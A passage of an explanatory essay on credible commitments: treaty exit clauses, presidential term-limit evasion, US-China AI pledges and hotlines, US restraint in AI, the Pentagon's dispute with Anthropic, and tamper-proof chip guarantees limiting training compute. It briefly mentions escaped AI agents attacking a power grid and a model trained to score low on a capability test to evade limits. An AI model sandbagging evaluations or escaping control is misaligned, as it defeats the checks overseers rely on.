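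Most exit clauses require advance notice but no reasons. Arms control treaties usually require reasons, but the departing state judges whether they are good enough. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences let either side leave if "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The United States used that clause to leave in 2002, after six months' notice.

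Recent departures vary in how closely they followed the rules.

| Treaty | What happened | Within the treaty's terms? | Notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 | Yes | Six months | Criticism, but no penalty |
| Landmine ban | Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty | The treaty has no suspension clause | None that the treaty recognises | Objections from other members |
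| International Criminal Court | Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019; Hungary gave notice in June 2025 | Yes | One year | The court can still try crimes from the period of membership |
| International Criminal Court | Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving at once | No, because an exit takes a year | None in the announcement | Criticism; their duties continue until a valid exit takes effect |
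| New START | Expired on 5 February 2026 | Yes | None needed | Each side lost the limits on the other's arsenal |

The 1997 landmine ban requires a departing state to give "a full explanation" of its reasons. The five countries that left all cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the ban and had not matched their restraint. Under the treaty, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. This rule is meant to hold members to the ban when mines are most tempting, but the five countries left while they were at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so it announced a suspension instead. The rule may even have encouraged the five countries to leave early, since they could not have left during a war.

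Leaving the International Criminal Court does not protect a leader from prosecution for what happened before the exit. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal in March 2018, weeks after the court's prosecutor began examining killings in his campaign against drugs, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In March 2025 the Philippine police arrested Duterte on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague, where the charges cover killings up to the day before the exit. The constraint still applied to him after the withdrawal, but it was enforced only because a later government, which had fallen out with his family, was willing to hand him over.

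New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The pandemic stopped on-site inspections in March 2020, and Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but could not make Russia resume inspections. Russia said it would keep to the warhead limit. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. When that ran out, neither had to give notice or reasons for letting the limits end. A treaty with an expiry date lets opponents of a constraint end it by waiting, unless its supporters can win a new agreement.

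### Presidents at the end of their terms

A term limit is the easiest constraint on a leader to check, because everyone knows the date when a president must leave. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 to 2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their final term tried to stay in power, and outside the strongest democracies about half did.

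None of them simply ignored the constitution. They looked for a lawful way round it, and about two thirds of the 60 attempts succeeded.

| What they tried | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Having the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor they could control | 6 | 2 |
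| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

Most of these presidents tried to change the rule before they would have had to break it, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its promise to pause. Counting only outright violations would therefore suggest that all of them complied.

All 16 attempts to abolish term limits altogether succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. Asking for more is unlikely to have caused the higher success rate, because strong presidents choose different methods from weak ones. Presidents who felt sure of winning probably tried to abolish the limits, while those who doubted their strength asked for one more term.

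Courts seldom stopped presidents who tried to stay beyond their term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that did, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. A court in Niger tried to stop the president there but failed. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president to stay.

Most failed attempts to get around presidential term limits met widespread public resistance. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba's supporters drafted an amendment, but he withdrew his support the day before it was due to reach parliament because he feared defeat. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned down the parliament building. An amendment is visible and takes time, so parties, unions, churches and students can organise against it. Protest does not always work. In Cameroon, Paul Biya's government used force against riots in which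 dozens of people died, and he kept his amendment.

The figures may understate what term limits achieve. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted he had wanted to stay on but said he never tried because he knew it would fail. His case does not appear in the data as an attempt, although the limit, or the people ready to defend it, had deterred him. But other presidents who never tried to stay may have wanted to retire anyway.

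A milder term limit may be easier to enforce. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to step down if the constitution lets them run again later. Their opponents can build strength in the meantime. On this view, the American rule that bars a president for life after two terms is a poor model for fragile democracies, because presidents have more reason to fight a permanent ban.

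### What lasting constraints have in common

Reciprocal benefits have the best support. A country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to its partners' markets, so the partners have a reason and a way to respond. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the escape clause for emergency relief had to compensate the members it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation, as Helfer notes. Human rights treaties offer no such exchange, and members of the landmine ban got no matching restraint from Russia. But retaliation can also end an agreement that would have survived the original violation.

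Domestic groups can enforce a constraint that other states have no interest in enforcing. In 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. An opposition party sued, and in February 2017 a court ruled that the government should have asked parliament first. South Africa revoked its notice two weeks later. The right to sue helps much less where the president controls the judges, as many of the term-limit cases show. Domestic groups there need enough public support to act without a court.

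The evidence for monitoring on its own is weaker. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight or transparency rules, and New START's inspections never resumed after the pandemic because Russia would not readmit inspectors. Partners can't punish a violation they never discover, so some monitoring is probably necessary, but it does little when nobody is willing or able to act on the findings. Term limits need almost no monitoring, and most of the failed attempts to evade them failed because people came out to defend the limits.

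When a treaty delays withdrawal, opponents have time to act and the government may change before the country leaves. Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, gave notice in November 2016 that his country would leave the International Criminal Court. He lost an election the following month, and his successor cancelled the withdrawal in February 2017, nine months before it would have taken effect.

But long notice periods and narrow exit clauses also affect who joins. Helfer points out that easy exit makes signing less risky, so more states will join and may accept deeper commitments. Easy exit also makes members less willing to invest in an agreement that their partners could soon abandon. If leaving is too hard, some states will stay out, and others will openly break the treaty when complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

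## How states could make promises about AI believable

States have hardly had to weigh making AI agreements easy to leave against making them demanding, because the promises they have exchanged so far are easy to keep. The most formal of these is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes as the first legally binding international instrument on AI.

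### What states have promised so far

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature obliges members to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, privacy and democratic processes when AI is in use. It leaves out most of what worries rival powers. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. That exemption would usually cover an unreleased model inside a company's data centre.

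Each member also chooses how to deal with private companies. It declares its choice when it joins and can amend the declaration at any time. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, members must report on what they have done. They meet to discuss problems and make recommendations, but the convention sets up no court like the one in Strasbourg. A member can leave on about three months' notice.

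The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. By late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, and it is not a Council member state. The EU declared that it would meet its duties regarding companies through its existing AI Act. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation, because the treaty requires little of the EU that it was not already doing.

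The United States and China have addressed military AI only in statements. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as covering "major" military actions, which is a much narrower promise. It is also unclear what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in an hour is involved in every strike,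 but has little time to judge each one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Xi put the aim even more broadly in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

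The incident hotline has a firmer text, since both governments published nearly the same three sentences after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue and had already held a first session.

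Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this limits what either country may build. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

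A hotline can still prevent a war that neither side wants, for instance if escaped AI agents from one country attack the other's power grid and the attack looks deliberate. But someone has to answer, and Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, by which time an AI incident could be over. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert.

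Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find a more hopeful precedent in the two countries' talks on avoiding military accidents at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical from them. That is a good case for starting with incidents, though neither government would learn which AI systems the other was training from regular talks about accidents.

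### Why a promise about AI is hard to believe

Even if the two governments agreed to limit how powerful their models could become, compliance would be difficult to check. Inspectors could count warheads under New START, but a training run is hard to tell from ordinary use, and an inspector who could tell the difference would probably also learn how the models work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that such inspections could speed up the race by passing technology from one rival to the other. A trusted third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could agree on one.

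The same model also has peaceful and military uses. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can find them in an enemy's software too. A state can therefore build most of a forbidden capability for a permitted purpose and break its promise only at the end.

Rules also go out of date quickly. Suppose two states cap the computing used in any training run at 10²⁷ operations, and better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a given model by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁷ operations when the states signed. The danger the cap was meant to prevent would have grown even though both states had kept their promise.

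The gain from cheating may also be unusually large, and it may make a state that cheats too strong to punish. If cheating brings a gain of 100 and the partner can take away 20 a year, then, ignoring discounting, a little over five years of the punishment that Downs and colleagues describe is enough to deter it. But if the state becomes too strong to punish after one year, it loses only 20 and keeps 80.

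### How the United States might show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what the United States could do if other governments feared it would use an advantage in AI to destroy them as states, which the paper calls trampling. They consider AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. The first country to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but a rival that believed in it might attack first to avoid being trampled, even at some risk of nuclear war. They define restraint as choosing not to threaten other states' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy.

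One objection is that Washington has no reason to do its adversaries such a favour. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be protecting itself, because a war with a near-equal would be ruinous even if it won. They cite periods in the Cold War when the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. Another objection is that companies, not the government, are building the technology, but rivals may not see much difference between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the result as a sign of American state power.

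Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to making such a promise credible. One, the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial then, so an aggressive government could accept it, wait until it had the advantage, and break the promise. This badly weakens public pledges. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments can punish a breach only if they keep some power to do so. Sunk costs are no more convincing, because a government that expected to dominate the world would willingly bear them.

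The other obstacle is the type shift problem. Signalling theory usually assumes that a state's intentions stay fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them, perhaps most of all when great power comes within reach. Lock-in theory starts from the same worry about successors, but here a foreign rival has it. Suppose a rival is certain that today's American leaders would never use an advantage over it to harm it. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that others will be in charge when the advantage arrives, and a 40 per cent chance that those others would use it that way, it still sees a 20 per cent risk of harm (0.5 × 0.4).

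The United States can reassure a rival more easily if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will be the one to get it. Suppose the rival initially sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that an American government would then use it against the rival. The rival would put the overall risk at 10 per cent. If it would attack first at any risk above 8 per cent, American promises would only have to lower its 40 per cent estimate to 32 per cent to remove that reason to attack.

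| | Rival is certain the United States will gain the advantage | Rival gives each step an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before any reassurance | 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 40% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10% |
| Risk if reassurance halves the last figure | 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 20% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% |
| Does the rival attack after reassurance? | Yes | No |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate Patell and Guest's reasoning that partial reassurance can be enough. The reassurance may not have to last forever either, since a rival may expect to catch up. In the hardest case, where everyone knows that only the United States will have these capabilities, Patell and Guest think credible promises would take both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

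A proposed alternative to signals is foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible afterwards. These would address the power shift problem more directly, because no penalty is needed to deter a government from something it cannot do.

They think Washington could begin working on three kinds of measures without major breakthroughs. The first is diplomacy. The second is changing the AI systems, such as by writing respect for sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, or by using hardware to keep the systems from having certain capabilities. The third is changing institutions, through personnel, internal rules on using AI, the handling of highly classified programmes, and war powers. For example, if a president needed Congress's consent to use an AI system against another state, more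 people would have to agree to break the promise, much as the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter its loans after 1688.

A published model spec would give foreign governments a text to quote. To believe a promise in it, they would also need to know that the military's own models followed it, since a government could train the promised rule into its public model and leave it out of another. Developers also replace their models every few months, so engineers would have to train the rule into each new model and let outsiders check it again.

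Making the rule permanent would solve that problem but create a worse one if the rule was badly designed. A model that refused to help with anything that endangered another country's government would protect a rival that had just invaded an American ally as well as a peaceful one. Waldron's objection to binding later generations to one generation's answer is stronger here, because nobody has experience of the situation the rule is for.

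Patell and Guest call some ideas speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not exist. These include escrow, in which a third party normally holds something valuable until agreed conditions are met, and systems that degrade automatically. Patell and Guest argue that governments should weigh restraint against other ways to avoid such a war, including keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries or not building superintelligence at all. They do not argue that restraint is the best option.

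### A government that refused a supplier's limits

This kind of restraint requires a government to let others limit its use of AI. In early 2026, the US Defense Department refused to let Anthropic, one of its suppliers, do so. The department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to seek contracts that allowed "any lawful use", and officials pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

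The department said it had no intention of using AI in either way, but it objected to the principle. Officials argued that existing law already governed what the military could do, and that a private company should not be able to overrule an elected government, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. It also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

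Anthropic held out past the Defense Department's deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the department six months to replace them. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms that might let a foreign adversary into military systems. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement that allowed all lawful uses, while citing existing law and policy as limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

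Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law, which kept Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts while that case continued.

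Both sides had a serious argument. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a supplier that can withdraw a model during a battle is a military danger. But the department partly controls what a limit of "lawful use" rules out, because the main American policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department can rewrite. Anthropic also had little power to enforce its limits, because the department could turn to OpenAI. Losing one supplier would have hurt the department far more if every developer had insisted on the same terms.

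The dispute concerned Americans' privacy and control over weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about how Washington would treat a promise to another state. Still, officials punished a company for refusing to remove limits on things they said they did not plan to do, and a foreign government would have reason to notice that. In June, Trump signed a memorandum to get the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it also calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable". This leaves the executive branch to set the limits, and any president can replace the memorandum.

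### Putting the promise in the chips

States that don't trust each other's intentions could try to agree on machines that would block cheating even if a government later ordered it. Petrie and colleagues propose adding a security system to AI chips for this purpose, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and monitor all data and instructions going in and out.

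The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done, using a secret key that never leaves the enclosure. Thousands of processors could combine their records to prove, for example, that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The enclosure wipes the key if somebody tries to open it. A state that broke into its own chips could therefore no longer prove that it was complying, and its partner would notice when the proofs stopped. The enclosure could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

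The processor can enforce rules as well as report on them. It might block a training run above a certain size, or allow one only with an unexpired licence. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could control the rules. An owner could also make a binding commitment by setting a rule that it cannot lift for a fixed time and using the chip to prove this to others.

Suppose that for 12 months, two states' chips block any training run above 10²⁷ operations. Neither state can lift the limit alone, but they can lift it together if it turns out to be a mistake. Three months before the limit expires, they decide whether to renew it, and a renewal takes effect only if the chips receive signed consent from both.

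| Months | If both agree to renew | If B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | The limit holds | The limit holds |
| Start of month 10 | Both sign, and the chips extend the limit to month 24 | A learns that B has refused, and A's own consent has no effect |
| 10–12 | The limit holds | The limit still holds for both |
| From month 13 | The limit holds | Both become free at the same moment |

The three months' warning lets A negotiate, improve its defences or prepare its own training run while B is still bound. Joint renewal also means that neither state can get 10 by racing alone. With the payoffs from the earlier race between two developers, each state now chooses between 8 if both pace and 4 if both race, so it renews. But if B came to think that it would win an open race, and valued racing at 9, it would let the limit lapse. The chips couldn't prevent this, because they can only stop B from cheating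 during the year.

Renewal also lets the two states update the limit. If algorithms again become three times as efficient in a year, the states would have to cut the limit to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations to hold models at the same level of capability. They could not adjust a permanent limit this way, and one that expired very soon would leave each state preparing for the other's exit.

The two states also need to settle what the chips do when a term runs out. In the example, the restrictions lapse. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that stop working unless they install regular firmware updates, for example every three months. If both governments had to approve each update, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. The possible rules that Petrie and colleagues list include workloads the chips would always allow, which could keep hospitals and banks running through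 a dispute. They also keep the enclosure's self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### What nobody has tested

No two rival states have ever relied on chips like these. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. The enclosure would have to withstand a government that owns the chip, has it in its own laboratory and can spend years attacking it. If B found a way in that left the key intact, its chips would keep producing proofs of compliance while A's stayed bound by the rules. A could then be worse off than with no agreement.

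A chip's security system can provide information only about that chip. Suppose a forbidden training run would take three months on all of B's chips. If B had secretly kept 5 per cent of them out of the agreement, the same run would take about five years on those chips alone. With 25 per cent, it would take one year, the length of the commitment. The states would therefore still need a good count of each other's chips, including older ones made without the security system, and would have to watch the factories that make new ones.

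Limits on computing are easier to verify than limits on what a model can do. Chips could run a standard test during training and stop if the model scored too high, but a developer might train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. A government might also replace the restricted chips in military equipment with unrestricted ones once a war began.

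The politics are just as uncertain. Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls to create some of the early demand for secure chips, and cited a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration withdrew that May. Washington has since further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Amodei wants both coordination with China and strict export controls. But if China cannot buy American chips, it will build its own, and Bessent says it is already ordering few of the most advanced chips it can still buy under licence. Washington would then learn almost nothing about Chinese training runs from a guarantee built into American chips alone, so Beijing would have to put one into its own chips and let American engineers examine the design.
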